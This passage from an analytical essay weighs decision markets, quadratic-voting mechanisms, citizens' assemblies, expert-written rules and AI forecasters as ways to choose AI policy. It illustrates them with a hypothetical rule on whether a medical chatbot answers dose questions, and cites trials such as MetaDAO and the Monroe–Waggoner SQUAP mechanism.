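| Applicant's own estimate of average deposits | With the grant | Without it | Difference |
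|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho | $185 million | $150 million | $35 million |
| Euler | $230 million | $188 million | $42 million |

Applicants have good reason to exaggerate what a grant would do, but Morpho expected about four fifths of its deposits to arrive without one. The foundation also committed $250,000 to a separate incentive campaign for Morpho in the first half of the year, and Morpho had approved its own $500,000 rewards package, so nobody can attribute the $207 million to the market's $100,000 grant.

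It is also unclear whether the traders picked the right project. Before trading closed, Kanv told them that Euler's deposits had already reached $230 million. If deposits had stayed at that level, Euler would have beaten Morpho, unless the two projects counted deposits differently. Walsh doesn't report results for the three losing projects, or a final price for Morpho that would show whether real money made the forecast more accurate.

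A month was a short time to judge the result. Walsh's update also puts Morpho's deposits on Unichain at $140 million in September, so either about a third of the money had left or the two figures use different definitions. People often move deposits to where rewards are highest, so a one-month contest favours a project that can attract deposits briefly. The same design applied to medical answers would miss slow changes, such as people losing the habit of asking a pharmacist.

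The market was expensive for its size. Traders exchanged $70,000 in total. The foundation committed $250,000 to Butter, the company that ran both this market and Optimism's, and, according to Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, set aside another $100,000 to subsidise trading. Those sums were also meant to support a second round with two grants of $400,000, but Walsh's update, published six weeks after that round was due to pick its winners, mentions only the first round. A government could justify such costs for an important AI rule, but a company would be unlikely to pay them to decide each setting in a chatbot.

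### MetaDAO and the amount of money involved

MetaDAO has normally governed itself through decision markets since November 2023, and it survived an attempt to buy its approval in 2024. Its traders sometimes overrule the people who run it. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* reports that they approved destroying some of its tokens against the team's wishes. At mtnCapital, an offshoot, traders chose through their bets to close the organisation and refund its holders. A committee of salaried members might have been slow to do the same.

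According to MetaDAO's own disclosure, published by Blockworks, the markets make all decisions, but three of six keyholders acting together can remove or cancel a proposal. These keyholders resemble the trusted gatekeeper that critics think every futarchy needs.

MetaDAO's financial record is mixed. Investors have put in more than $13 million through rounds that the markets approved, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. But revenue fell from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't show whether traders made good decisions, because no similar organisation decided on the same proposals by ordinary vote. Cryptocurrency prices and new customers also affect revenue far more than most proposals do.

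MetaDAO has a practical advantage that a health regulator would lack, because its decision markets start with money in them. It helps other projects sell their first tokens, and it ran six such sales in the last quarter of 2025. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* explains that a new project's trading pool automatically sets aside part of its money for decision markets. MetaDAO's traders also bet on the price of a token, which they can check every minute. An AI company could copy this by betting on its own shares, but the share price would reflect an overdose only to the extent that it led to lawsuits or lost customers.

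Decision markets remain small. In October 2026, the investment firm Galaxy reported in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* that they governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, or about $2.3 million each on average. Companies have less experience with binding markets than with markets that only forecast. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all run prediction markets for their own staff, and Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) describes these trials as small, with varying success.

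### Ten decisions judged in hindsight

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), an article in the journal Frontiers in Blockchain, reports that futarchy would have made the same choice as members' votes in all ten decisions it examined from VitaDAO, an online organisation that funds research on ageing. No one traded, so this is weaker support for futarchy than it sounds. The researchers looked up what happened after each decision, estimated what would have happened under the alternative, and assumed that a market would have chosen the option with the higher value.

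In one case, members voted on whether to fund a new company, Fission Pharma. The researchers scored approval as 1, because the company launched, and rejection as 0, because they assumed it would not have launched without the money. The vote was 51.6% in favour, so members found the decision difficult. Real traders would have faced the same uncertainty, but the researchers already knew that the company had launched.

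The researchers also tried raising and lowering the value of the rejected option by 20%. This did not change the results, but where the value was zero it couldn't have, because 20% of zero is zero. The exercise shows only that some decisions about research can be turned into questions with a measurable answer. The researchers acknowledge that it does not validate real markets.

Their data on 13 scientific DAOs are more informative about whether anyone would trade. VitaDAO averaged about 40 votes per proposal, and in one AthenaDAO vote, six of roughly 470 token holders took part. Most of the organisations whose pace the researchers measured made at most one proposal a month. At that pace, traders would have few chances to learn from their mistakes, and they would have even fewer with a regulator that adopts a handful of AI rules a year.

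### Experiments with discussion groups

Laboratory studies can remove many of the problems that spoiled the blockchain trials. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) assigned 227 people to groups that each used one of four methods to answer ten factual questions with percentages. Some groups met and talked. Nominal groups combined discussion with private estimates. Delphi groups gave anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. The remaining groups traded in a prediction market.

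Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. The markets did worse than the ordinary meetings on three questions and better on none, while Delphi beat the meetings on two. The markets added little to a simple average of what people had thought beforehand. Traders were the least satisfied with their method and found it the hardest to use.

This result counts against using a market when everyone knows roughly the same things. No participant had information that others lacked, so the experiment did not test the situation in which Hanson expects markets to do best. A choice between dose rules would probably be closer to that situation.

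A much larger experiment used questions about world events that people could research. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams that could share information and discuss their reasoning. The forecasts covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined probabilities for systematic errors. Stated probabilities had the greatest advantage early in long-running questions, when a legislature would need a forecast about an AI rule.

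That is the best evidence here that discussion can compete with betting on questions of fact. But it comes from teams of practised forecasters who received scores, and an assembly of residents meeting for a few weekends would have no such record to weigh. The outcomes were also known by the end of the tournament, while the effects of an AI rule might take a decade to appear and still be hard to separate from other changes. The forecasts did not decide anything, so nobody could gain a grant or defeat a law by distorting them, and no bets depended on which policy somebody chose.

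## Designs that use both public values and market forecasts

In futarchy, the public sets the welfare measure but has no vote on the referral rule. In an assembly, forecasters are witnesses, and members can ignore them. Some designs give both the public and forecasters a formal role, so that neither group decides alone.

Monroe and Waggoner (2024) point out in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* that almost all formal methods of group decision-making pool either preferences or information. Their mechanism, SQUAP, pools both. Participants buy votes for the option they want, and forecasters bet on how each option would affect everyone else.

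### Buying votes

SQUAP builds on quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and the total price in dollars is the square of the number bought. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The third vote alone costs $5, so only someone who cares a lot will buy it. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a person who cares twice as much buys about twice as many, whereas an ordinary vote counts mild and strong preferences equally.

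Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, say that no other pricing formula has this property. The usual explanation assumes that every voter has the same chance of changing the result. They show that this assumption is false when people vote strategically, but that in very large groups quadratic voting still comes close to choosing the option with the greatest total value.

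### How SQUAP works

SQUAP aims to choose the option with the highest *V* + *B*, where *V* is the total value, in dollars, that participants put on the option and *B* is its expected effect on outsiders.

Suppose 100 members of a patients' cooperative must choose the dose rule for an assistant that the wider public will also use. Sixty members would each pay up to $10 to have the answering rule, and 40 would each pay up to $10 to have the referral rule. The procedure has five steps:

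1. Forecasters bet on how much each rule would benefit outsiders. They settle on $100 for answering and $500 for referral.
2. Members buy votes at quadratic cost. They can also buy votes against an option, which count as negative.
3. A computer adds simulated voters to represent the outsiders. Here there are 50, and each values answering at $2 and referral at $10, which makes $100 and $500 in total.
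4. The computer picks a rule at random. An option with a vote total of *A* gets a weight of e^*A*, and its chance is its share of the weights.
5. Officials later measure the effect on outsiders and pay the forecasters, using the weighted payouts that Chen and colleagues designed for decision markets.

Members buy votes until another would cost more than they expect it to gain them. If a member pays $5 times the square of the votes bought on each option, the chance *p* of the referral rule solves

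ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (900 − 700) ÷ 5,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.93.

| | Answering rule | Referral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value to members (*V*) | $600 | $400 |
| Forecast effect on outsiders (*B*) | $100 | $500 |
| *V* + *B* | $700 | $900 |
| Members' votes | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Simulated votes | −2.6 | +2.6 |
| Total votes | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Chance of being chosen | 7% | 93% |

Each member spends about four cents. The answering rule would have had the 93% chance without the simulated voters. With them, the decision has an expected value of 0.93 × $900 + 0.07 × $700 = $886, or 98% of the best possible result.

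Unlike futarchy, SQUAP lets people vote on the rule itself, so someone who opposes all medical advice from AI can buy votes for referral.

### What the guarantee is worth

A member who wants the answering rule might lie in the betting stage to make referral look bad. SQUAP deters this by making large errors expensive. For example, organisers could set the expected penalty for a false forecast at one-tenth of the squared error, in dollars. Shifting a forecast by $10 would then cost $10, and shifting it by $100 would cost $1,000. No member has more than $10 at stake, so nobody gains by shifting a forecast by more than $10. Shifts of up to $10 could change the $200 gap between the rules by at most $20.

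For two options, Monroe and Waggoner prove that SQUAP achieves at least 1 − O(*T*^(−2/5)) of the best possible *V* + *B*, so the fraction lost shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−2/5) as *T* grows. *T* is the total value of the best option divided by the largest value that any one participant puts on an option. In the cooperative, *T* is 900 ÷ 10 = 90, and the full formula guarantees only about 70%. At a *T* of 10,000, it guarantees about 96%.

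The guarantee fails when one participant has a very large stake. If the best dose rule is worth $100 million in total and an AI company would gain $50 million from the rule it prefers, *T* is 2 and the formula provides no guarantee. Barring the company from voting would not help if it could still bet, because it would profit from a false forecast that changed the decision.

The proof also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, so a poor patient who would suffer badly without answers could count for less than a rich one who finds referrals annoying. It requires participants to know one another's values, the last trader to know everything the other traders know, and officials to be able to measure the effect on outsiders. With three or more options, the general guarantee for the voting stage falls to one divided by the number of options, though other researchers have proved better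 results under extra assumptions.

SQUAP shows that the same people can vote and forecast without necessarily corrupting either task, but it is still far from practical for choosing an AI rule. Its weakest assumption for the dose rule is that participants know what each option is worth to them before they hear any forecasts, because many patients would want referrals only if they expected fewer overdoses as a result.

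### The public sets objectives and experts write rules

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) deal with this problem by asking the public only about objectives. Experts then write rules that they expect to achieve those objectives. The researchers tried this on chatbot conversations about mental health, which they divided into requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk cases.

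About 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should achieve or avoid, and submitted more than 1,000 statements. Only about ten people voted on each statement, so software predicted the missing votes. A language model turned the statements with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts edited them. Another group of about 300 Americans then voted on the objectives. An objective passed if it had the support of more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of every demographic group. One objective for high-risk cases was that the user avoids impulsive actions.

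Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each final set of objectives. An earlier exercise by some of the same researchers asked the public about a whole policy for such conversations and got 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that people who disagree about what works can still agree on what they want. That is plausible, but near-unanimity is also easy to reach when nobody has to give anything up, as with the public constitution.

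For each kind of conversation, the experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules, such as never promising users that a recommendation will improve their symptoms. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score on an objective is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt, and its overall score is the unweighted average across objectives.

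That average gives every objective equal weight, which is a value judgement. Suppose experts score the referral rule at +0.8 for preventing overdoses, −0.6 for prompt care and −0.5 for respecting adults' choices. The average is −0.1, so the rule looks slightly harmful. If preventing overdoses counted three times as much as each other objective, the score would be +0.26. Voters in the experiment ranked their objectives, but the formula does not weight them by rank. The score also depends on how many experts expect an effect, not on how large the effect would be.

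To test the rules, the researchers had a language model grade how well 65 chatbot answers followed them. The grades closely matched mental health experts' ratings of whether the answers served the objectives, with a correlation of 0.84. For a pair of answers, one that the experts rated well and one that they rated badly, the model would give the first a higher grade about 96% of the time.

So written rules can stand in for experts' judgement of an answer. Nobody measured what happened to users, so we don't know whether the experts were right. The public sample was also unusually keen on AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 survey. No known follow-up has trained a released model this way.

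### Experts and markets as judges of means

Experts can write a new rule, whereas a market can only price rules that somebody has proposed. Experts can also answer within days. But nobody in this experiment scored their predictions against what later happened, as a market would have.

How organisers question experts seems to matter. Konya and colleagues checked which rules were most useful for predicting whether an answer served the objectives. A rule's usefulness had a slightly negative correlation with experts' personal support for it (−0.17) and a slightly positive one with their estimates of how it would affect each objective (+0.23). These correlations are weak and come from a small test, but they give some reason to ask toxicologists what a dose rule would do before asking whether they like it.

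*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a forecasting competition that ran for several years to compare a market with teams that stated probabilities. The two were statistically tied, while small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less skilled ones. These results make betting itself look less important. A regulator could get much of a market's benefit by scoring toxicologists' forecasts and giving more weight to those with the best records. A market would still have the advantage of being open to people the regulator hadn't thought to invite, such as a pharmacist.

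### Forecasts as evidence for an assembly

In a simpler design, an assembly hears forecasts along with its other evidence and then decides. The Forecasting Research Institute already produces conditional forecasts of policies from panels of experts and skilled forecasters. *Evidence vs Democracy*, by Breckon, Hopkins and Rickey, gives practical advice on presenting evidence to small groups of citizens. No assembly is known to have received prices from a decision market, so it is unclear whether members would understand them, ignore them or defer to them.

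An assembly would decide after seeing a decision market's prices, which brings back decision selection bias and makes the prices less reliable as evidence. The Tony Blair Institute describes a different kind of bet, which needs no refunds because it settles whichever policy officials choose. In its example, American health officials in February 2020 ask traders whether, a year later, those officials will conclude that endorsing masks would have been the better policy. An assembly could ask traders whether an independent panel will decide next year that referral was the better dose rule. The forecast would then be no more reliable than the panel's judgment, and an interest group could try to bribe the panel's members.

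Traders can also forecast the public's verdicts, an approach Buterin calls distilled human judgement. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a small real-money trial in which traders bet on how one person would rate 16 films. That person rated five of them, far too few to show whether such forecasts would be accurate. An assembly with time to study only five of 100 chatbot settings could let traders forecast what it would have decided about the rest. It would pick the five at random after trading closed, as in Dynomight's plan for expensive trials.

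Combining argument and betting in one system has proved harder. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) wanted to reward traders for being open about their reasoning. They worked out how people could bet on claims and on the logical links between them, but they could not add the planned features for expressing doubt and changing one's mind without exposing the system to damaging attacks.

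### AI forecasters in place of traders

Some supporters of futarchy propose making up for the shortage of traders with AI forecasters, which can answer any number of questions and need no refunds.

On ordinary questions about future events, AI is now about as accurate as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, which makes the comparison less reliable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct test. Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.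 The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 test were still human.

Some of this accuracy may come from traders. For questions taken from prediction sites, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 beat that price after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 scored worse. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that leading language models give probabilities as good as the market consensus but do not break even as traders. If AI replaced the traders on a dose rule, it would have no market price to start from.

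AI also does well on questions without a market price. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard of questions about data series, such as economic statistics. These questions suit a machine that can look up a long history of data, but an untried AI rule has no such history.

Choosing between rules also requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each rule. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They were more hopeful about AI's ability to separate cause from correlation. An AI can estimate every combination of ten yes-or-no factors at modest cost, whereas markets would need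 traders for each combination. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advertises a tool that forecasts the result of each option in a decision as a causal question, but the company's description is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to measure accuracy on causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can replay a year in a real country under a different dose rule. However, forecasters who do well in the game may do worse outside it.

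Forecasts about AI have been poor. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one of these famous mathematics problems within months. Forecasters could also badly misjudge the effects of a dose rule, because those effects depend partly on how fast models improve.

Whoever trains a forecasting model can also bias its forecasts. A company that sold both the medical assistant and the forecaster could lower the estimate of overdoses without trading. A regulator could use models from several companies and choose them by their past accuracy. Selecting for accuracy would matter because a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

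### One dose rule from start to finish

No government or company is known to have fully combined public values with market forecasts. The hypothetical procedure below separates voting from forecasting, as SQUAP does, but it has no random draw and nobody buys votes. It would be run by a statistics office that AI companies do not fund.

1. A legislature starts the process and promises a vote on the result. A majority of legislators can refuse. If a company ran the process voluntarily, its executives could refuse.
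2. Several hundred residents choose the objectives: fewer overdoses, prompt care and respect for adults' choices. Under the thresholds that Konya and colleagues used, any demographic group can block an objective if 34% of its members do not support it.
3. Pharmacists, doctors and patients write the options. They add a *packet rule*, under which the assistant explains the dose printed on the packet and refers anyone who wants to take more. The office can block an option by ruling that it is too vague to forecast.
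4. Toxicologists with good forecasting records and AI models from several companies forecast the results of each rule. They cannot block a rule, but a mistake that they share could sink one.
5. An assembly of 100 residents hears the forecasts, questions the forecasters and votes. A rule needs 60 votes, so 41 members can block it.
6. If the forecasters expect another option to do better on every objective, the assembly must vote again and needs 70 votes to confirm its choice. In that case 31 members can block it.
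7. The legislature votes on the rule and can reject it. A court can strike it down if it violates a protected right.
8. After a year, the office publishes the results, scores the forecasts for the adopted rule and reports to a new assembly, which can reopen the question.

Suppose the forecasters keep the earlier figures for answering and referral and add the packet rule:

| Per million users in a year | Answering rule | Referral rule | Packet rule |
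|---|---|---|---|
| Overdoses | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Delays in care | 140 | 380 | 180 |
| Adults who feel wrongly refused | 20 | 500 | 90 |

A member who counts an overdose as 50 times as bad as a delay, and ignores refusals, gives the three rules harm scores of 390, 480 and 330. One who counts it as 100 times as bad gets 640, 580 and 480. The two members disagreed when answering and referral were the only options, but both now choose the packet rule. The assembly can therefore adopt it without setting an official weight for an overdose. No other option does better than the packet rule on all three objectives, so step 6 does not apply.

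The forecasts for the two rejected rules will remain untested unless the office runs a trial. People who distrust AI may still be less likely to join the assembly, and the company may still hold the records that show whether its assistant contributed to an overdose. Like the gatekeeper of a futarchy, the office has a lot of power because it chooses the forecasters and decides which options are clear enough.

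Each chance to block a rule also favours the existing one. A good rule with a 90% chance of surviving each of five stages has only a 59% chance of surviving them all (0.9⁵). A company that already lets its assistant answer dose questions can therefore keep the answering rule by causing delay at any stage, even if it doesn't win the argument. The legislature could remove that advantage by imposing the referral rule until the process ends, but the delay would then harm patients who cannot easily reach a doctor or pharmacist.
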